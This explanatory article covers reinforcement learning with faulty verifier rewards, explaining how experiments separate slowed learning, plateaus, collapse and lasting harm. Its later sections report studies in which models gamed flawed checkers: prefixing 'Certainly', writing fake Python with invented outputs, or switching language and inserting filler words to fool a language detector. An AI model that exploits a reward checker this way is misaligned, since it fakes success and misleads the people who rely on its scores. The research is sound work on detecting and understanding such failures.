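# How experiments tell lasting harm from slower learning when an AI system is trained on a wrong reward

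## What is the difference between lasting harm and slower learning?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and scoring. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more likely. This is now a standard stage in training large language models, where the task may be solving a math problem or writing code, and the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer.

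A system trained on a partly wrong reward often does worse at the real task than one trained on a correct reward. The shortfall is fairly easy to measure, but it has three possible explanations. The system may only be learning more slowly, in which case more training would close the gap. It may keep falling short for as long as the reward stays wrong. Or the wrong reward may have changed the system in a way that persists even after the designer corrects the reward. A developer would train longer in the first case, fix the reward in the second, and perhaps go back to an earlier copy of the system in the third. A single comparison after a fixed amount of training is consistent with all three.

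### How training with a checker works

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. For a language model, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the situation is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens. So "policy" and "model" are nearly interchangeable here. A training step is one update of the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step. An experimenter can use it to test the model as it was at step 500, for example, or to restart training from there under different conditions.

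Post-training is the set of methods that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the newest of them. RLVR suits experiments on wrong rewards because the reward comes from a program, which an experimenter can deliberately introduce errors into.

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, say four, and a checker (or verifier) gives each answer a 1 if it accepts the answer and a 0 if it rejects it. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts one of the four answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected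 one about −0.58. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, whether the answers were all right, all wrong and rejected, or all wrong but accepted.

Now suppose the checker also accepts one of the three wrong answers. The average reward rises to 0.5, both accepted answers get an advantage of +1, and the update reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

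The true reward is the score the designer intends, such as whether an answer is correct, and the training reward is the score the algorithm actually uses. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards, and a false negative is a right response that it rejects. Both are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, and a study in which language models acting as judges approved a response that contained only a colon.

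It also matters what an error depends on. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it does not depend on the question or the response once the response's correctness is given. A checker that flips one verdict in five by lot makes random errors. A systematic error is tied to some property of the task or response, as when a checker rejects every right answer written as a fraction. A policy can learn to stop writing fractions, but it cannot learn to dodge a coin flip. For the same reason the rate of a random error stays constant over a run, whereas a systematic error that is rare at the start may touch nearly every answer later on. (For random errors, theory ties the speed of learning to Youden's index, the rate at which the checker rewards right responses minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones.)

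All the comparisons require the held-out score, which is performance under the true reward on tasks the model did not train on. The training reward cannot replace it, because that reward can rise while correctness falls, under conditions that Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The true reward on the training tasks is not enough either, since a model can do well on those tasks by remembering them.

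### Delay, plateau and collapse

A learning curve plots the held-out score against the number of training steps. Its ceiling, or asymptote, is the level it approaches as training continues under fixed conditions. Judging the effect of a wrong reward requires at least two learning curves, one from the misspecified run and one from the clean control. In the misspecified run, the training reward differs from the true reward for all or part of training. The clean control is identical except that it uses the true reward throughout.

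Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in the checker of an arithmetic task, sort the harmful outcomes by the shape of the curve:

- Delay: the score lags the clean control but reaches the same ceiling.
- Plateau: the score rises and then levels off below the clean control's ceiling.
- Collapse: the score falls as training goes on, in bad cases to almost nothing.

Delay and plateau are defined by where the curve ends up, so nobody can label an unfinished run as either with certainty. A collapse is visible while it happens, although one run that began to collapse started to recover after about step 100.

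A flat curve is also no sign of harm by itself, because every learning curve eventually flattens, including the clean control's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, treats the usual plateau as saturation, meaning that training has brought out nearly all the success the original model could produce on the task and further steps mostly waste money. It recommends comparing the rewards within each group of answers to the same question. If those rewards still differ while the average is near its ceiling, the run is saturated. If all the answers in each group began earning the same reward early in training, the learning signal disappeared. This advice is sensible when the checker is sound, but a faulty checker makes the logged rewards suspect. A flat stretch then counts as a plateau in the sense used here only if it is below the clean control's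 ceiling.

### Two runs with the same score

A constructed example shows how little one measurement can settle. Let the held-out score after *t* training steps be

score = A(1 − exp(−t/T)),

where A is the ceiling and T sets the pace. After T steps a run has covered about 63% of the way to its ceiling, and after 3T steps about 95%. The clean control has A = 0.90 and T = 150. One misspecified run has the same ceiling but a slower pace, with T = 350. The other learns at the control's pace towards a lower ceiling, A = 0.71.

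| Training step | Clean control (A = 0.90, T = 150) | Delayed run (A = 0.90, T = 350) | Plateau run (A = 0.71, T = 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

At step 500, both misspecified runs trail the control by about 0.18, and they differ from each other by less than a thousandth, so no held-out test of ordinary size could distinguish them. By step 1,000 they are far apart, and by step 2,000 the delayed run has caught up with the control while the plateau run has not improved.

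At step 250, the delayed run is 0.12 behind the run that is about to get stuck, even though the delayed run will eventually lose nothing. An experimenter who stopped there and ranked the checkers by the damage visible so far would keep the wrong one.

The whole curve gives more information than its last point. Between steps 400 and 500, the delayed run gains about 0.07 and the plateau run about 0.02, so a careful reader would suspect the difference from the slopes. But the example uses a smooth formula, and real curves are noisy and may not follow it.

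### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that a wrong reward "hurts performance", the claim may answer any of these:

1. Is there a gap at this training budget?
2. Is there a gap at the ceiling while the reward stays wrong?
3. Is there a gap after the designer corrects the reward?

Both misspecified runs in the example have a gap at a budget of 500 steps, but only the plateau run has one at the ceiling. The example can't be used to measure the gap after correction, because the reward is never corrected. If the designer repaired the checker at step 1,000 and continued the plateau run on the true reward, the score might climb from 0.71 to 0.90 at the control's pace. In that case the wrong reward was holding the score down, and ordinary training could undo any damage to the weights. Or the score might rise slowly to 0.80 and stay there. The two runs would be identical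 up to step 1,000, but only the one that stays at 0.80 would be a candidate for lasting harm, meaning a held-out gap that remains after the reward is corrected and training has continued for a stated length under a stated procedure.

A plateau in the score is thus weaker evidence of lasting harm than it looks, and so is a collapse, even a deep one. A policy that has picked up one bad habit might drop it within a few steps of training on the correct reward, and its score would then recover quickly.

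Damage can, however, outlast the wrong reward that caused it. If a collapse makes right answers so rare that none appears in a group, even a perfect checker gives every answer a 0, so every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found the same problem without a wrong reward. They took a language model that solved none of the problems in one family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, and trained it on a correct pass-or-fail reward. It made no progress until after a warm-up phase that gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Because the model had never been trained on a wrong reward, this is evidence about the mechanism but not about how often wrong rewards trigger it.

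Some disagreements in the literature come from mixing up the questions. Gupta and Joshi compare a mathematical analysis, in which random errors slow learning but leave the final level intact, with experiments in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The experiments ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, so they partly measure performance after a set amount of training. They also used a KL penalty, a term that holds the policy close to its starting point. With this penalty, the errors can lower the highest level the policy can reach, so longer training may not close the gap. Neither result shows what would have happened if the reward had been corrected.

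### Why no experiment can prove permanence

A model whose performance stays flat throughout a training run might still have improved with more training. After the warm-up, the model of Sun and colleagues solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 further steps, then jumped to solving nearly all of them. An experimenter who stopped at step 400 would have wrongly concluded that the model was stuck. On a harder family of puzzles, the same recipe produced no complete solutions during the whole run. The finished run can't show whether that model was permanently stuck or needed more training.

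Training length is only part of the difficulty, because the level at which a model stops improving depends on the training procedure as well as the model. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps with 16 answers per question. Another 535 steps with the same setup raised its mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.02, while 191 steps with 512 answers per question raised it to 63.03. The advantage was small (a third of a percentage point in a paired test at equal computing time, over more than 10,000 problem instances), but the larger number of answers improved a model that more of the original training had hardly helped.

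The contrast is much larger in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), which studies proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on tasks that include simulated robotics. With standard settings, performance stopped improving before ten billion interactions with the environment, but with over a million copies of the environment running in parallel, it kept improving up to a trillion. Changing the size of the algorithm's outer update step during training was enough to cause or end a plateau.

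Continuing to train with the same settings is itself a choice of procedure, and it can hurt performance. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run with unchanged settings led to a sharp drop on a programming benchmark. The remedy was to reset the optimizer's internal state and the reference policy, which is the copy of the model that a KL penalty measures drift against. If that run had followed a period of training on a wrong reward, the drop could easily have been mistaken for lasting harm.

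One convincing recovery refutes the claim that the damage was permanent in that set-up, but a failure to recover shows only that recovery takes longer than the experiment lasted or needs a procedure that the experiment did not use. Training cannot continue forever, and *What Broke & Why* is right that most flat curves are not worth pursuing, so a claim of lasting harm has to include its conditions. An example is that after 1,000 steps on the wrong reward and 2,000 on the true one, with the algorithm and settings unchanged, the held-out score was still 0.10 below the clean control's. In the constructed example, 2,000 steps is more than four times what the control needed to get 95% of the way to its ceiling, so such a gap would be worth taking seriously, whereas it would mean very little after a corrective phase of 100 steps.

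## Which reward errors should only slow learning, in theory?

A gap that survives a long corrective phase is easier to interpret if theory already predicts which reward errors can lower the performance a model can eventually reach and which can only slow its learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives such a prediction for GRPO with a checker that makes random errors. It concludes that, as long as the checker is better than chance, its errors change how fast the model improves but not the performance it eventually reaches. A real run can depart from this prediction if any of the derivation's assumptions fails.

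### From one update to a learning curve

Take a single question and sort the model's possible answers into right and wrong. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong one, so that its accuracy on the question is 1 − p. If the checker rewards right answers at a true positive rate TPR and wrong answers at a false positive rate FPR, Youden's index is

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − (false negative rate) − (false positive rate).

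A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. J is negative for a checker that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A checker that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.6.

On average, then, a right answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), which gives J/σ(p). The average reward over all answers is q = TPR − Jp. Because each reward is either 0 or 1, σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

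The next step is to find how far this advantage moves the model. Let z be the log-odds of a wrong answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). Averaged over the answers the model might sample, one update changes z by −η · p(1 − p) · J/σ(p), where η is the step size. The factor p(1 − p) is there because the algorithm learns from contrast, and a group in which nearly every answer is right, or nearly every answer is wrong, offers little of it. A small change in z in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the factor enters a second time:

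dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)².

Here t counts training steps. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero. If J = 0, it stays the same on average, and if J is negative, it rises towards one, so training should collapse. The size of J affects only the speed. The errors of a checker with a positive J should therefore slow learning without lowering the accuracy the model eventually reaches.

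Real questions have several right approaches and many wrong ones. Rad and colleagues extend the equation to that case by adding a factor that is always positive, so it cannot reverse the direction of learning. The factor is smaller when the model spreads its probability over many different answers, so a model that makes many different mistakes unlearns them more slowly than one that keeps making the same mistake.

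### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on Python problems that come with unit tests (short checks that run the code and compare its output with the expected output). They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct, then flipped them at random, at rates they chose. Every run used GRPO with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, and lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through 10,239 problems. They repeated each condition with five random seeds. The held-out score is the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt. It was about 12.8% before training.

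| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Held-out score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The results match the theory's predicted boundary at J = 0. The score barely changed at J = 0 and rose at every positive J, but at the slightly negative J the model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems.

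The speeds fit the equation less well. It predicts that, at any given accuracy, the run with J = −0.1 should move at least roughly ten times more slowly than the clean run. Yet over the same number of steps, that run lost 12.6 points while the clean run gained 8. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation: a deteriorating model may write longer answers that hit the length limit, and the training software gives those a reward of zero. Some right answers would then lose their reward too, which would push J below −0.1. This is plausible, but it also means that the error rates an experimenter sets may differ from those the model trains on.

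The two runs with J = 0.3 have the same index but different scores. The early stage of training explains this difference better than the late stage does. Rad and colleagues take the lower score under false positives as support for their late-stage results, but those results favor the run with false positives, as the next calculation shows. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ(p) is about 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only, so the run with false negatives should start out more than twice as fast. According to the equation, it would stay ahead until both runs reached about 87% accuracy, and then fall behind. (This treats all the problems as equally hard, which they are not.) An experimenter who ranked the two checkers after 1,410 steps could therefore get the opposite order from one who trained to the end.

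The experiment does not settle whether noisy and clean runs reach the same final score. Scores under positive J were still consistent with a shared ceiling when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the final level. The experiment supports the role of J's sign in this set-up, but the claim of a shared ceiling rests on the mathematics.

### What the derivation assumes

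The equation describes a bandit, a problem where the learner repeatedly picks one option, receives a reward and faces the same choice again. Each question is a separate bandit, and each complete answer is one option. But a language model uses the same weights for all questions, so an update on one can improve or worsen its answers to another. The derivation also doesn't cover questions outside the training set. The sign of J did predict the held-out scores, but this is an empirical finding about one model on one kind of task.

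The derivation also assumes the error rates are fixed. If they drift, the equation still gives the direction at each moment, but J can start positive and later become negative. Systematic errors can break the prediction this way because their rate can grow during a run.

The theory makes two further idealizations about sampling. First, the equation tracks the average update, whereas a real run estimates it from a handful of answers, with random fluctuations that shrink as one over the square root of the group size. When J is close to 0, the average update is so small that these fluctuations can determine the run's outcome. Second, the theory assumes that the starting model sometimes gives a right answer. If it never does, p is exactly 1 and the equation keeps it there forever, as with the model of Sun and colleagues before its warm-up.

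The prediction of a shared ceiling applies to unlimited training with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. These two conditions help explain why experiments on random errors have produced conflicting results. GRPO also usually clips its updates, which limits how much a single update can change an answer's probability. Clipping matters less, because Rad and colleagues show that for small steps it leaves the equation unchanged to a first approximation.

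### How long "only slower" can last

Rad and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that training time grows as 1/J, so a checker with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. The rule doesn't hold throughout training, because J is divided by σ(p), which behaves very differently under clean and noisy checkers once most answers are right. An experimenter therefore can't simply double the budget and compare again.

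With a perfect checker, σ(p) is close to √p when p is small. The equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −η p^(3/2), and its solution approaches

p ≈ 4/(η²t²).

Once there are false negatives, σ(p) no longer shrinks to zero. The checker keeps rejecting some right answers even when the model makes no mistakes, so σ(p) levels off at σ₀ = √(FNR(1 − FNR)), where FNR is the false negative rate. The equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −(ηJ/σ₀)p², and the solution approaches

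p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt).

Doubling the training time thus cuts the remaining mistakes to a quarter with the perfect checker, but only to a half with the noisy one. If the noisy checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, then J = 0.6 and σ₀ = 0.4. By these formulas, the noisy run then needs about 3.3 times as long as the clean one to reach 1% mistakes, and about 10.5 times as long to reach 0.1%.

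The two formulas hold only late in training. Solving the full equation for a model that starts at 20% accuracy gives similar figures, with time in units of 1/η:

| Accuracy reached | Perfect checker | 20% errors each way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 22.7 | 80.7 | 3.6 |
| 99.9% | 66 | 685 | 10.4 |

The rule of thumb predicts a ratio of 1.67, which is close up to 90% accuracy but badly wrong above that. This is because when 99% of answers are right, a perfect checker gives nearly every answer the same reward, so the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the difference between right and wrong answers to about 10. The noisy checker also rejects a fifth of the right answers, so its rewards vary more and the normalized difference is only about 1.5.

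The remaining gap can look small in percentage points but large in mistakes. When the clean run reaches 90%, the noisy run is at about 70%. When the clean run reaches 99%, the noisy run is at about 94.6%, and at 99.9% it is at 98.7%. The gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 1.2, which a held-out test with a few hundred questions could easily miss. But the noisy run goes from making three times as many mistakes as the clean run to nearly thirteen times as many. A developer who needs very few failures would consider that a real shortfall, even though it counts as a delay under the equation.

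Hard questions have the same problem at the other end of the curve. If the model starts out answering a question correctly only 1% of the time and the checker is perfect, the equation gives 19.7 units of time to reach 50%, against 3 units from a start of 20%. If the checker is wrong 20% of the time in each direction, getting from 1% to 50% takes about 75 units, nearly four times as long, because rewards for wrong answers hide the rare right one. The learning curve would look flat for most of that time.

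The long finish comes specifically from false negatives. If a checker's only errors are false positives, σ(p) still shrinks as mistakes disappear, and late in training p ≈ 4/(η²Jt²). For J = 0.6, the run takes about 1.3 times as long as a clean one, however far training goes. This is why the run with false positives should eventually pull ahead in the comparison at J = 0.3.

The long finish also depends on the algorithm. Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, and Gupta and Joshi point out that J then scales the learning signal exactly. σ(p) drops out of the equation, so a checker with J = 0.6 multiplies the training time by 1.67 at every accuracy. With the same checker and model, the proportional delay could therefore stay fixed under one algorithm and grow under another.

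### A changed reward that keeps the best policy

The analysis so far concerns random mistakes in the reward. One kind of systematic change, however large, provably leaves the best policy the same. It comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal.

Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the fault with an example in which each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1 in total, so the agent earns more by going back and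 forth forever than by finishing, and more training reinforces this behaviour instead of correcting it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds the following bonus to each move from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ, at most 1, is the weight the learner gives to a reward that arrives one step later. In the cycling example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and γ = 1, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

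The proof uses the same cancellation. Along any path, each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, so only the potential of the starting state remains (with the potential at the end of the task set to zero). Every policy's expected total reward from state s therefore falls by Φ(s), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the added reward takes any other form, a designer who knows nothing more about the environment cannot rule out that a policy that is worse at the real task will earn the most reward.

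An experimenter can test this by training one run on the true reward and another on the true reward plus a potential-based bonus. The second run's training reward may differ greatly from the true reward at every step, but both runs have the same best policy. Because the bonus preserves the ranking of all policies, it also preserves the ranking within the limited set that a particular network can represent. If the second run ends with a lower held-out score on the training task's own starting states, the gap must come from optimization (how the learner explored, how its estimates began or when the run stopped) rather than from which policies the reward favors.

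Q-learning keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based bonus to the reward has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s), the potential of state s, to the starting estimates for that state. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates and, under the usual rules for choosing actions, have the same probability of taking each action next.

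So the bonus can speed up learning or slow it down. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on the distance to the goal can substantially reduce learning time. But Wiewiora notes that if the starting estimates are too low, a learner may need time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions before it finds the goal even once. On all but small tasks, no experiment could run that long. The held-out curve would stay flat throughout and look like a permanent failure, even though the best policy under the changed reward is provably the right one.

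The test case suits tasks with a reward at every step, such as grid worlds and simulated robots. It has little use in the simplest form of RLVR, where each finished answer gets a single score. A potential-based bonus would add the same total to every answer to a given question. GRPO would remove that bonus when it subtracts the group's average score, so training would proceed as if the reward had not changed.

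### A lower ceiling that correction removes

Random errors do more than slow learning when the training objective includes a KL penalty. The algorithm then maximizes the average training reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the penalty's weight and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

The best policy for such an objective has a simple form. It takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp(average reward/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (Rad and colleagues use the same formula for a single penalized update.) The multiplier is exp(TPR/β) for a right answer and exp(FPR/β) for a wrong one. Dividing the first by the second shows what happens to the odds of a right answer:

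new odds = starting odds × exp(J/β).

Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and β = 0.3. A perfect checker multiplies the odds by exp(3.33), or about 28, and the best policy is right about 88% of the time. A checker with J = 0.4 multiplies them by only about 3.8, and the best policy is right about 49% of the time. Longer training cannot close this 39-point gap, because raising accuracy further would add more penalty than noisy reward. The learning curve therefore reaches a true plateau, although the same errors would only have slowed learning if there had been no penalty.

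The gap depends strongly on β. At β = 0.1 the two ceilings are about 99.98% and 93%, and both approach 100% as β approaches zero. A report that random errors lowered the final level is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the weight of the penalty. The penalty also reduces the harm from a bad checker. With J = −0.1 and β = 0.3, accuracy settles at about 15%, whereas without a penalty it would keep falling almost to zero.

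These figures apply to the plain objective. Group normalization changes them because it divides the reward by a standard deviation that depends on the accuracy. Rad and colleagues analyze a version with both features and find the same pattern. For any positive β, there is one stable resting point, which is above the starting accuracy if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and below it if J is negative.

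In theory, correcting the reward removes this kind of plateau, because the best policy depends only on the starting model, β and J, not on the run's history. If the designer repairs the checker while the policy is at 49%, J becomes 1 and the best policy is again the one that is right 88% of the time. The errors lowered the best policy's accuracy only until they were corrected, so they did no lasting harm. The policy may still recover slowly, for the reasons already given for slow progress.

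However, the reference for the penalty has to stay the same. Suppose the experimenter repairs the checker and at the same time makes the current policy, which has 49% accuracy, the new reference. The multiplier of 28 now applies to odds of about 0.95, which raises the ceiling to about 96%. The repaired run could then finish above a clean control that still has the old reference and a ceiling of 88%, and it would look as if a period of bad rewards had improved the model.

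## Does training for longer settle the question?

Theory predicts that the misspecified run and the clean control will reach the same ceiling only with unlimited training, which no experiment can provide. Training for longer settles the question if the misspecified run catches up. If it does not, an experimenter needs evidence about why its score stopped rising. Egashira and colleagues tracked the checker's errors as well as the model's score throughout training, which makes their experiments unusually informative here.

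### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues trained two open language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could train on a faulty reward and still record the true reward at every step. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new questions, so the true reward during training also measured performance on unseen questions. Both models started at a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with a correct checker.

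After training, Egashira and colleagues tested each model on 500 new questions, with 16 answers to each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and their label for each kind of error.

| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 | (clean control) |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 | Delay |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
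| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that contain a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct value | 66.9 | 50.8 | Plateau |
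| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

The label "delayed" fits Qwen well, since all six of its runs with that label ended within 3.4 points of the clean control. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind the control when the checker rejected half of the right answers at random, and 8.9 points behind when it rejected right answers without the formula marker. Calling these two runs delayed is a forecast, because neither caught up during the experiment. The forecast is reasonable for the random errors, since theory predicts a slow finish after false negatives. Delayed runs of a larger model, OLMo3-32B, trailed by more after only 250 steps. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to the shorter training, and they may be right, but the model was different too.

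The two models also differ in which kind of random error is worse. At a 50% error rate, false positives did more harm than false negatives in Qwen, while the reverse was true in OLMo. For runs that start at 20% accuracy, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the run with false positives overtakes the run with false negatives at about 80%. These runs ended not far above that level, so it isn't surprising that the order differs between the models.

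Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the arithmetic, but they took longer to start improving than in the other runs.

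Systematic false positives were much more harmful, provided the model could learn to trigger them. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and the true reward levelled off far below the control's. When the checker accepted any answer of a length within a set interval, the models had trouble hitting the interval, so the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and most of those runs were only delayed.

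### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

The checker treated "Certainly" and "python" the same way, but the models answered differently depending on which word was rewarded. A model rewarded for "Certainly" started with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, the second model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

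Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*. They sample answers from the starting model, compute each answer's advantage under the true reward, and average over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in Sₜ.

Sₜ is the set of answers containing the trigger, and A*(y) is the advantage that a correct checker would give answer y. Suppose one of four answers to a question is right. Its advantage is then +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. A phrase in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while a phrase only in wrong answers has −0.58.

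To test the idea, they chose about 60 three-word phrases that the starting model used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They then trained a separate model for each phrase, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
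| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up copying its instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct answers. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because correct answers earned the reward without them and the phrases disappeared before the model learned to rely on them.

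An experimenter can compute both quantities before training, so they are useful for deciding which runs to extend. The evidence is limited, because each phrase had only one run, planned for 300 steps instead of 500, and 18 runs hit a time limit before step 300, the shortest at step 186. The results also depend heavily on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through assistant training, never wrote "python", so rewarding the word left its learning curve close to the control's. But the same model collapsed when trained with checkers that accepted approximate answers, at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%.

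The initial error rate is a poor substitute for this analysis. Egashira and colleagues cut the approximate-answer interval in half, so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value. This checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### How much does a flat curve prove?

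By itself, a flat curve at the end of these runs is weak evidence of a plateau. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, followed a cosine schedule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/N)),

where N is the planned number of steps. If the minimum is zero, a common setting, the rate in a 500-step run is down to about 10% of its peak at step 400 and 2% at step 450 (ignoring the short warm-up, in which the rate rises to its peak). The last 100 steps then supply only 1.3% of the run's total learning rate. Almost any curve would look flat there.

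A run can look stuck because its learning rate has decayed, even when it could still improve. The constructed delayed run from the first section, with a ceiling of 0.90 and T = 350, gains 0.07 between steps 400 and 500 at a constant learning rate. If progress per step is proportional to the learning rate, the same run under a cosine schedule gains only 0.004 over those steps and finishes at 0.46, just over half of its ceiling.

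The false positive rate is better evidence for the approximate-answer plateau. It was near 1 by about step 50, when the learning rate was still about 98% of its peak, so the schedule can't explain why progress stalled. If a model gets half of its answers right and all questions are equally hard, about 88% of its groups of four contain both accepted and rejected answers with a correct checker. With a checker that also accepts 99% of wrong answers, about 2% do. Even those groups teach the model only to stay within the tolerance, because an exact answer and a near miss earn the same reward.

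Egashira and colleagues report the loss of signal, but that the plateau would persist in a longer run is inferred from this loss. Training with the same checker for another 500 steps at the full learning rate would test the inference directly. When they alternated the faulty checker with a correct one, the plateaus mostly turned into delays, which supports the inference.

A model that plateaus like this may not have lost much ability. With 16 attempts per question, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, against 91.0% for the clean control. It still produced right answers often enough for a correct checker to find and reinforce them. The model trained on "python" solved only 4.0% of the questions at least once.

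### Deciding when to stop

A common way to decide when to stop training is to fit a straight line to the held-out score over a recent window, say the last 100 steps, and check whether the slope could still be large enough to matter. Single steps are too noisy for this. In the arithmetic experiments, each step's true reward comes from 256 answers, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points or more. The experimenter should also divide the slope by the learning rate in that window. In the constructed example, the delayed run's slope per step falls almost to zero under the cosine schedule, but its slope per unit of learning rate barely changes.

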